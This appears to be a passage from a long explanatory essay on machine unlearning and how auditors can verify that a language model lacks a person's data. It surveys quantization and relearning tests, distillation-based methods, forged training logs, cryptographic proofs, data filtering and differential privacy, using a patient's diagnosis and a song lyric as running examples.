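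With this test, unlike the others, the auditor can't accidentally teach the knowledge back to the model, because simple rounding adds no information to the weights. Anything the rounded model knows must already have been in the unlearned one.

More recent methods are much better at preventing rounding from recovering the knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) confirmed recovery above 80% in some settings and reduced it by requiring changes large enough to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) largely prevented recovery on the books, but on news articles the model's score for remembered facts rose by about 9 points after rounding, to 29 out of 100.

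Passing the quantization test shows that the edit was bigger than the rounding step. A large edit can still hide knowledge instead of removing it, so an authority can count a failure against a company but should not accept a pass alone as proof that the knowledge is gone.

### The relearning test

In a relearning test, the auditor briefly retrains the unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge returns faster than the model could have learned it afresh. The simplest version trains the model on the removed facts and counts the steps until it can reproduce them. But this training also teaches the model those facts, so if they return after 50 steps, it's hard to say whether that is faster than learning them for the first time.

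In Deeb and Roger's test, the developer makes the model unlearn a large group of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of different events. The auditor then retrains the model on some of these facts and tests it on the rest. Since the retraining can't teach the model the held-back facts, if it can now state them, they must have been in the weights all along, and the retraining only reversed whatever stopped the model from giving them.

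They applied this to Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each subject they divided the facts into five groups of 157, retrained on 628 facts and tested on the other 157. Unlearning used plain text and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't pass merely by learning to avoid one format. They tried gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and measured

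recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the model kept its other abilities. A model with no knowledge would still score 25% by guessing on four-option questions, so its recovery rate would be well above zero but far below 88%.

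Two further experiments show that the test measures what it is meant to. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, then retrained a model that had never seen any of them on some of those years. Its accuracy on the held-back years was at most 31.2%, so the retraining itself revealed very little about them. In the second, they stored such birth years in the first half of a model's layers and ran unlearning only on the second half, so the knowledge was certain to remain. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

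The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact separately, reversing this for some facts might not reveal the others. Benchmarks can also make a method look more effective than it is if the facts to be removed are invented ones that the model learned in a short extra round of training. With the random birth years, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found, in models that handle images as well as text, that knowledge from the main training stage fades more slowly during unlearning than knowledge added later. The hospital letter was in the main training data, so a company's results on invented authors are weak evidence that it has removed the patient's information from the model.

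The test is awkward to apply to a single diagnosis, because retraining on it would leave nothing to hold back. The company could apply the same unlearning procedure to a few hundred patients' records, and an auditor could retrain the model on most of them and test it on the rest. If the held-back diagnoses returned, the company's method would have failed. If they didn't, the patient would have good evidence that the method works and weaker evidence that it removed her own diagnosis. For the lyric, the auditor should retrain on other songs, since much of a song's last verse can be guessed from its first.

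### Why speed alone can mislead

Some audits test for remaining knowledge by measuring how fast a model relearns it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can learn the right answers quickly even when its internal representation contains no information about them. The model they construct does so in a single training step.

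Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. Researchers can multiply certain weights in a language model by a number and divide others by the same number without changing any output. Rosati and colleagues did this to a model with 6.9 billion weights. Before the change, it needed 125 training updates to reach 60% accuracy on a set of hazardous biology questions. Afterwards it needed 225, although its knowledge had not changed.

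This is a serious problem for any audit that counts steps. It matters less for Deeb and Roger's design, because a model with no information about the held-back facts can't answer questions about them however quickly it learns the others. But if a model learns slowly, retraining could end before its hidden knowledge appears, so an auditor should try several learning rates and avoid stopping early. Deeb and Roger did both with a model built to resist retraining, and they recovered the knowledge there too.

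### Methods that hold up better

Since 2025, researchers have developed methods that survive much tougher audits. Lee, Foote and colleagues used distillation. They made models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, then trained new models on the outputs of the old ones. In some cases the new models relearned the removed material about as slowly as models that had never seen it. This is because a new model starts from random weights and sees only the old model's outputs, so knowledge that doesn't affect those outputs can't pass to it. Distillation helped less where the first round of unlearning was poor, as with RMU on arithmetic.

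Training a fresh model is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where a higher α destroys more of the old model and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained without the material, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. These were small models that had to forget a language or a skill, which is a different task from forgetting one patient. On a more realistic model, Gemma 2 2B, UNDO again slowed relearning but lowered a general knowledge score by 4.88% on average. The researchers blame this on too little distillation.

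Xiao and colleagues tried to make unlearning last. They found that a model's internal activity varies mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the model mainly along these directions, and retraining on related facts often reverses more than 90% of the change. Their method removes these directions from the calculation, so unlearning then changes the model along the many minor directions, which are more specific to the forgotten facts. The table shows accuracy in Deeb and Roger's test for RMU and for the strongest combination that Xiao and colleagues tried. Guessing would give about 25%.

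| Forgotten facts | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining | Strongest combination, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 63.8% to 64.7% on a standard exam, compared with 65.1% before unlearning. Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning mostly hides knowledge was correct for the methods of 2024 but not for the best current methods.

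*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) gives a similar explanation and tests it on facts about real people, which are closer to the patient's case. After retraining, its method's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best result from five older methods. This ratio may overstate the method's success, because the older methods kept so little of their effect that a multiple of it can still leave much of the knowledge in place. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes a more useful comparison, with a model that was never trained on the data. One variant of its method stayed close to that model throughout retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material.

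These retraining runs were short. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that their defenses withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance for several hundred steps at most. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports resistance for up to 10,000 steps in models whose training data was filtered to exclude the material. No unlearning method has been confirmed to last that long. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that RMU, an unlearning method, falls further behind such filtering as models get larger.

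### Knowledge the model can work out again

Even if an edit completely removed a fact about a patient, related facts that the model still knows could reveal it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives an example in which a model had apparently unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still knew that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. Given these two facts, another model could infer the fact that the first model had apparently unlearned.

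*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a stricter goal called deep unlearning, in which nobody can infer the forgotten fact from what the model retains. The developer has to find the facts that support the inference and remove some of them too. If the model knows that the patient takes an anti-seizure drug and lost her driving license after a blackout, the developer would have to remove one of those facts as well. For a well-documented person, the developer might have to remove many facts, possibly including some that other people have good reason to look up.

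*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues more generally that removing training data and suppressing outputs can't substitute for each other. Removing data, even by completely retraining the model, doesn't guarantee anything about its outputs. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's personal photographs of the character. To prevent this by removing data, a developer would have to decide whether to remove every holiday photo with a Mickey Mouse costume in the background.

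Users can also put the knowledge back. If someone pastes the hospital letter into the prompt, the model can discuss the patient's epilepsy even if its developer has removed that fact. Unlearning also can't control what people do with a model's innocent answers. Bogen and colleagues add that unlearning often affects material it wasn't meant to change, so a company that removes one patient's record might make the model worse at answering questions about epilepsy.

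Which failure matters depends on the patient's complaint. If she objects that the company used her letter without permission, removing it from the model addresses her complaint, but an output filter does not. She may have no further claim if the model can still guess about her from other people's lawfully used data. If she fears that an employer will learn her diagnosis, removing the letter may not help, because the model could still guess the diagnosis correctly.

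Unlearning provides inconclusive evidence in copyright disputes. A company might remove a song, show that the model still writes something very similar, and argue that the model hadn't copied the song. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, since other copies may have stayed in the data. A songwriter who argues that a change in the output shows copying has a better case, but not a conclusive one, because two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently.

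### When imperfect unlearning may be enough

The best reply to all this is that the law seldom demands certainty. Bogen and colleagues accept this, and suggest that courts and regulators might ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than seek massive fines when some trace remains. They cite a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the EU required Google to remove certain links from its European results, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users from reaching them. Google did not have to delete the underlying pages.

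Several legal tests for models, including the EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous, also depend on likelihood. Suppose unlearning lowers the chance that a prompt produces the diagnosis from 1% to one in a million. That could well be enough for this one fact if the model is hosted and customers can't retrain it, and the company could also keep its filter.

The same edit offers much less protection in an open-weight model, because only one person has to undo it. An employer is unlikely to retrain a model to find out about one job applicant, but if a hobbyist reverses the unlearning and uploads the result, anyone who uses that version can get the diagnosis by asking an ordinary question. The authority should therefore judge the likelihood of recovery by the most capable person who might try.

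In copyright, the outcome would depend on which test a court adopted. Lemley and Cooper's ease-of-extraction test would probably clear a model that recites the lyric only after retraining on other songs. Cooper and Grimmelmann's broader test might not clear it, because that test could cover retraining that supplies none of the lyric's words.

An order to erase the diagnosis appears stricter. But very strong unlearning might satisfy it without removing every trace, if weights no longer contain a person's data once nobody is reasonably likely to extract it. No court seems to have decided whether that is so. A company that wanted to rely on this argument would need results from a retraining test that an outsider designed and ran for more than a few hundred steps.

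## Proving that a model never learned the data

The company could avoid the argument over what unlearning leaves behind by showing how it trained the model. If it never used the patient's letter, or anything else that mentions her epilepsy, nobody has to search billions of weights for her diagnosis. Tests of a finished model reveal only what specific prompts, probes or retraining runs bring out. Evidence about the training can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but outsiders need a way to check it.

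### Retraining all of the model or part of it

Researchers judge every unlearning method against retraining from scratch without the item, which takes about as much computation as the original training. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a version that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice.

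If the hospital letter is in shard 7, the other models were never trained on it. The company goes back to the copy of model 7 that it saved before training on the letter's slice, removes the letter and continues training from there. With 20 equal shards, this takes at most a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

The time saved shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had too little data to learn from.

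These models sorted items into categories. A chatbot built this way would have to run all 20 models for every token and combine their probabilities. SISA would also help little with removing the lyric, because hundreds of copies scattered at random would almost certainly end up in every shard.

### What an edited model has to match

Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. An auditor therefore can't expect an unlearned model to match a retrained one weight for weight, so Bourtoule and colleagues compare distributions of models instead. Unlearning is exact if training on the letter and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without it.

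Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set S of possible models,

P(edited model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both 0, unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA meets the exact standard only if people's deletion requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. This condition is easy to break, because people often ask for deletion after seeing something in a model's output. The paper also obtains guarantees for requests that do depend on published models, by choosing the shards independently of one another.

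### Why the weights can't prove it

The standard describes a procedure, but an authority usually receives only a file of weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the weights alone can't prove whether a model was trained on particular data, because different datasets can produce the same weights. A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and truthfully say that training without the letter might have produced it.

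A training log may not prove that a model was never trained on the letter, because a dishonest company could falsify it. The log lists the weights at each step and the batch of examples that produced the next step, so an auditor can repeat any step and compare the results. But each step depends only on the average effect of its batch. The company could look for another batch, without the letter, that has nearly the same average effect, and write that batch into the log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and prove that it gets easier as batches get larger, because the averages of large random batches converge.

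The researchers tested this forgery on a small model that reads handwritten digits. For a training step that had used the example to be deleted, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged step's weights differed from the recorded weights by only about one part in a million, measured as the distance between the two sets. They concluded that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular algorithm, and only if outsiders can inspect how it ran.

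Later work gives more reason to trust logs. Honest repetitions of the same training also differ slightly, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise and found that the errors in existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who tolerates only the normal noise would catch those forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves for two simple kinds of model that as the auditor's tolerance is reduced, the set of data that could pass as a forgery shrinks in proportion.

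This makes forging a smaller threat than it seemed in 2021, but nobody has ruled out better forgeries. The auditor also has to check the starting weights, which are supposed to be random. If they come from a model already trained on the letter, the log doesn't prove that the final model never learned it, even if every later step is genuine.

### Records and proofs of training

Replaying an entire training run takes as much computation as the original run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce that computation with a signed record that the developer can add to but not alter. At each step their software stores a fingerprint of the data and a compressed summary of the weights, and it repeats a random 1% of the steps. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long in their main tests. The system caught nearly every substitution large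 enough to poison a model.

A single letter is much harder to catch. If the company secretly used it in k steps and the software checks each step with probability 1%, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If a verifier checks a random 1% of training steps, it has a 1% chance of catching hidden data that was used in only one step. The data must be used in 299 steps for that chance to reach 95%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a company that hides a whole medical archive but unlikely to catch one that hides a page. Liu and Sharma say their method protects against false claims that an item was withheld from training only if the verifier can see the training data.

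Cryptographic proofs can check every step of training while keeping the data secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a developer can use such a proof to show that it followed a public training algorithm. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of the dataset without revealing them. If the developer later swaps in another document, the proof fails. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends this to rules about which documents a developer may use, also without revealing the documents.

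The main obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is 7,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that some newer proofs certify only one property of the training and need less computation.

Another option is secure hardware called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that auditors must then trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer, and that researchers have so far demonstrated the method only for fine-tuning and small models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) keeps most of the work on ordinary machines and has the secure processor recompute samples of it afterwards.

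Proofs can also document a deletion. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes an earlier scheme in which the developer keeps a list of fingerprints of its training items. When someone asks for an item to be deleted, the developer moves its fingerprint to a second list, retrains, and proves that the new model came from the shorter first list. The patient can check that her letter is on the second list without seeing anyone else's data. But no such proof shows that the developer destroyed the old weights. *ZK-APEX* (2025) treats secure deletion as a separate problem and guarantees only that the deployed model is the unlearned one.

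All of these methods link a model to the dataset it was trained on. An auditor still has to establish that the dataset contains nothing about the patient's epilepsy, and a search for the fingerprint of one letter would miss a retyped copy or a newspaper article about the leak.

### Keeping the data out from the start

Developers already filter some training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates before training to reduce memorization, and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all the data. The patient can learn from such a statement that a filter existed, but not whether it caught her letter.

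The best evidence that filtering works comes from removing whole subjects from the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. A first filter flagged documents with at least two words from a list. In one version, a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove from the last part of the training data, and this took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms, though suitable text might be expensive for an attacker to collect.

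Filtering whole documents can miss short passages. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, kept English pages for its training, but some of those pages contained French quotations, and the model picked up basic French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore removes individual tokens instead of documents, with the aim of keeping medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing.

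In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model against medical knowledge during pretraining, in addition to filtering. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's performance on medical articles then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. This might help a developer trying to keep a dangerous subject out of an open-weight model. It would be an odd remedy for the patient, because training a model against a text requires processing that text.

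An attacker can teach a filtered model virology from any textbook, but can't teach it one woman's epilepsy diagnosis without already knowing it. Filtering out every mention of her illness would therefore be harder to undo than filtering out biology. But catching every mention is difficult. The company can't remove epilepsy as a subject, so its filter would have to recognize when a name and an illness belong together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors, high costs and damage to data quality among the reasons large datasets are hard to filter.

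### When a deleted text comes back

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether deleting exact copies of a passage from the training data stops a model from completing it. The researchers trained models, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of them. Some passages remained in the data as near-duplicates or in shorter overlapping pieces, and others were easy to predict, such as counting sequences. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

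They then did this on purpose by fine-tuning a model on altered text that shared no long sequence with the target. The model completed passages it had never seen in that form. A dishonest company could do the same with the lyric and then truthfully report that a search of its data finds no copy.

Whether a model reproduces someone's personal details can also depend on text about other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model* (2025) studied 177 email addresses that models began to reproduce only after further training on other text. When the researchers removed text containing matching names and repeated that training, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the addresses. A search for the letter alone could miss such text.

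### Differential privacy

Filtering fails if the developer overlooks something. Differential privacy protects records that the developer never noticed, by limiting how much any one record can change the model. Let D be the training data with the patient's letter and D′ the same data without it. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ,

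and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. This closely resembles the standard for approximate unlearning, but here it applies to every record from the start, without anyone asking for deletion.

The usual method changes each training step. The program computes how each record would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, adds the adjustments together and mixes in random noise. The shrinking limits the effect of any single record, and the noise helps to hide it.

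Suppose ε is 2 and δ is negligible. Someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the company trained on the letter, which is odds of 1 to 99. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, so the probability can rise to at most about 7%. Unlike any test of a finished model, this guarantees a limit that holds whatever the person does with the weights, including retraining them or using a method invented ten years later.

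The limit weakens quickly if several records contain the same fact, because ε grows with each one.

| Records with the fact | Odds can multiply by | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 36% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 99.99% |
| 10 | 485 million | practically 100% |

If a fact appears in ten records, the factor is e²⁰, and the guarantee gives almost no protection. The model might still not reveal the fact, but the mathematics no longer rules out that it will. Differential privacy gives no useful assurance for a lyric that appears on hundreds of websites unless the developer removes the duplicates first.

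The other number, δ, allows for a small probability that the main limit fails. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. The definition would permit a procedure that published each record with probability δ. With roughly 12.7 billion records in 13 trillion tokens, such a procedure would publish one or two of them. VaultGemma's noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but δ still has to be judged against the number of records. It also grows when a fact is repeated, reaching about 0.8% for a fact that appears in ten records.

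A record in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. If the hospital letter were split across two sequences, the second row of the table would apply. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so in the worst case a document that appeared once on the web gets the protection in the third row.

Google tested *VaultGemma* on about a million training passages and found no memorization, exact or approximate, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The way *VaultGemma* was trained also made it less useful. It performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and it scored 11% on a general knowledge quiz, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because the training procedure treats rare public facts the same as private ones.

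Differential privacy limits each record's influence on a model but doesn't remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that it doesn't replace unlearning, since a model that learned nothing from any record would learn nothing at all. A strict reading of an erasure order might therefore still require retraining. But for a single letter, a small ε would be good evidence that the likelihood of extraction is "insignificant", which is the EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous.

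Nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer added the noise it promised. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a secure processor generates the noise and updates the model. Ordinary graphics chips do the heavy computing, and the secure processor rechecks random samples of their work.

### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
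|---|---|---|
| Nobody extracts the item through the hosted service | Those prompts rarely produce it there (the 3/n bound) | A filter may be hiding it |
| An auditor with the weights finds no sign of it | Those prompts and probes don't reveal it | Another prompt or probe might |
| An outsider's long relearning test brings nothing back | The edit didn't just hide the knowledge in a way that retraining undoes | Facts hidden one by one, or a longer attack |
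| Verified differential privacy with a small ε | No single record changed the model much, whatever the attack | Facts in several records |
| Verified training on a fixed dataset | The model came from that data and nothing else | The item may be in the data in another form |
| The same, plus an independent search that finds no copy or paraphrase | The model never had the item to learn | The model may infer the fact from related ones |

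The fourth and fifth rows address different questions, and their order depends on the item. Differential privacy is more useful for a letter that nobody knew was in the data, and a verified dataset for a song with many copies. A developer's statement that it filtered the data or retrained the model should not be in the table until someone has checked it.

The patient has the best chance of reaching the last row, because her name is a good search term and an independent auditor could read every document that contains it. The songwriter needs a search that also catches misspelled and partial copies. The manufacturer can show that its leaked document was not in the training data, but the number 214 appears in millions of documents, so no search could show that the model was never trained on it.

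An auditor can only search data that still exists. If the company deletes its training data after a complaint, it may destroy its best evidence that the letter was never there. Before deleting the data, the company could let the auditor search it and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. The options in the last two rows are unavailable for models already on the market whose developers kept neither the data nor a reliable record of it.
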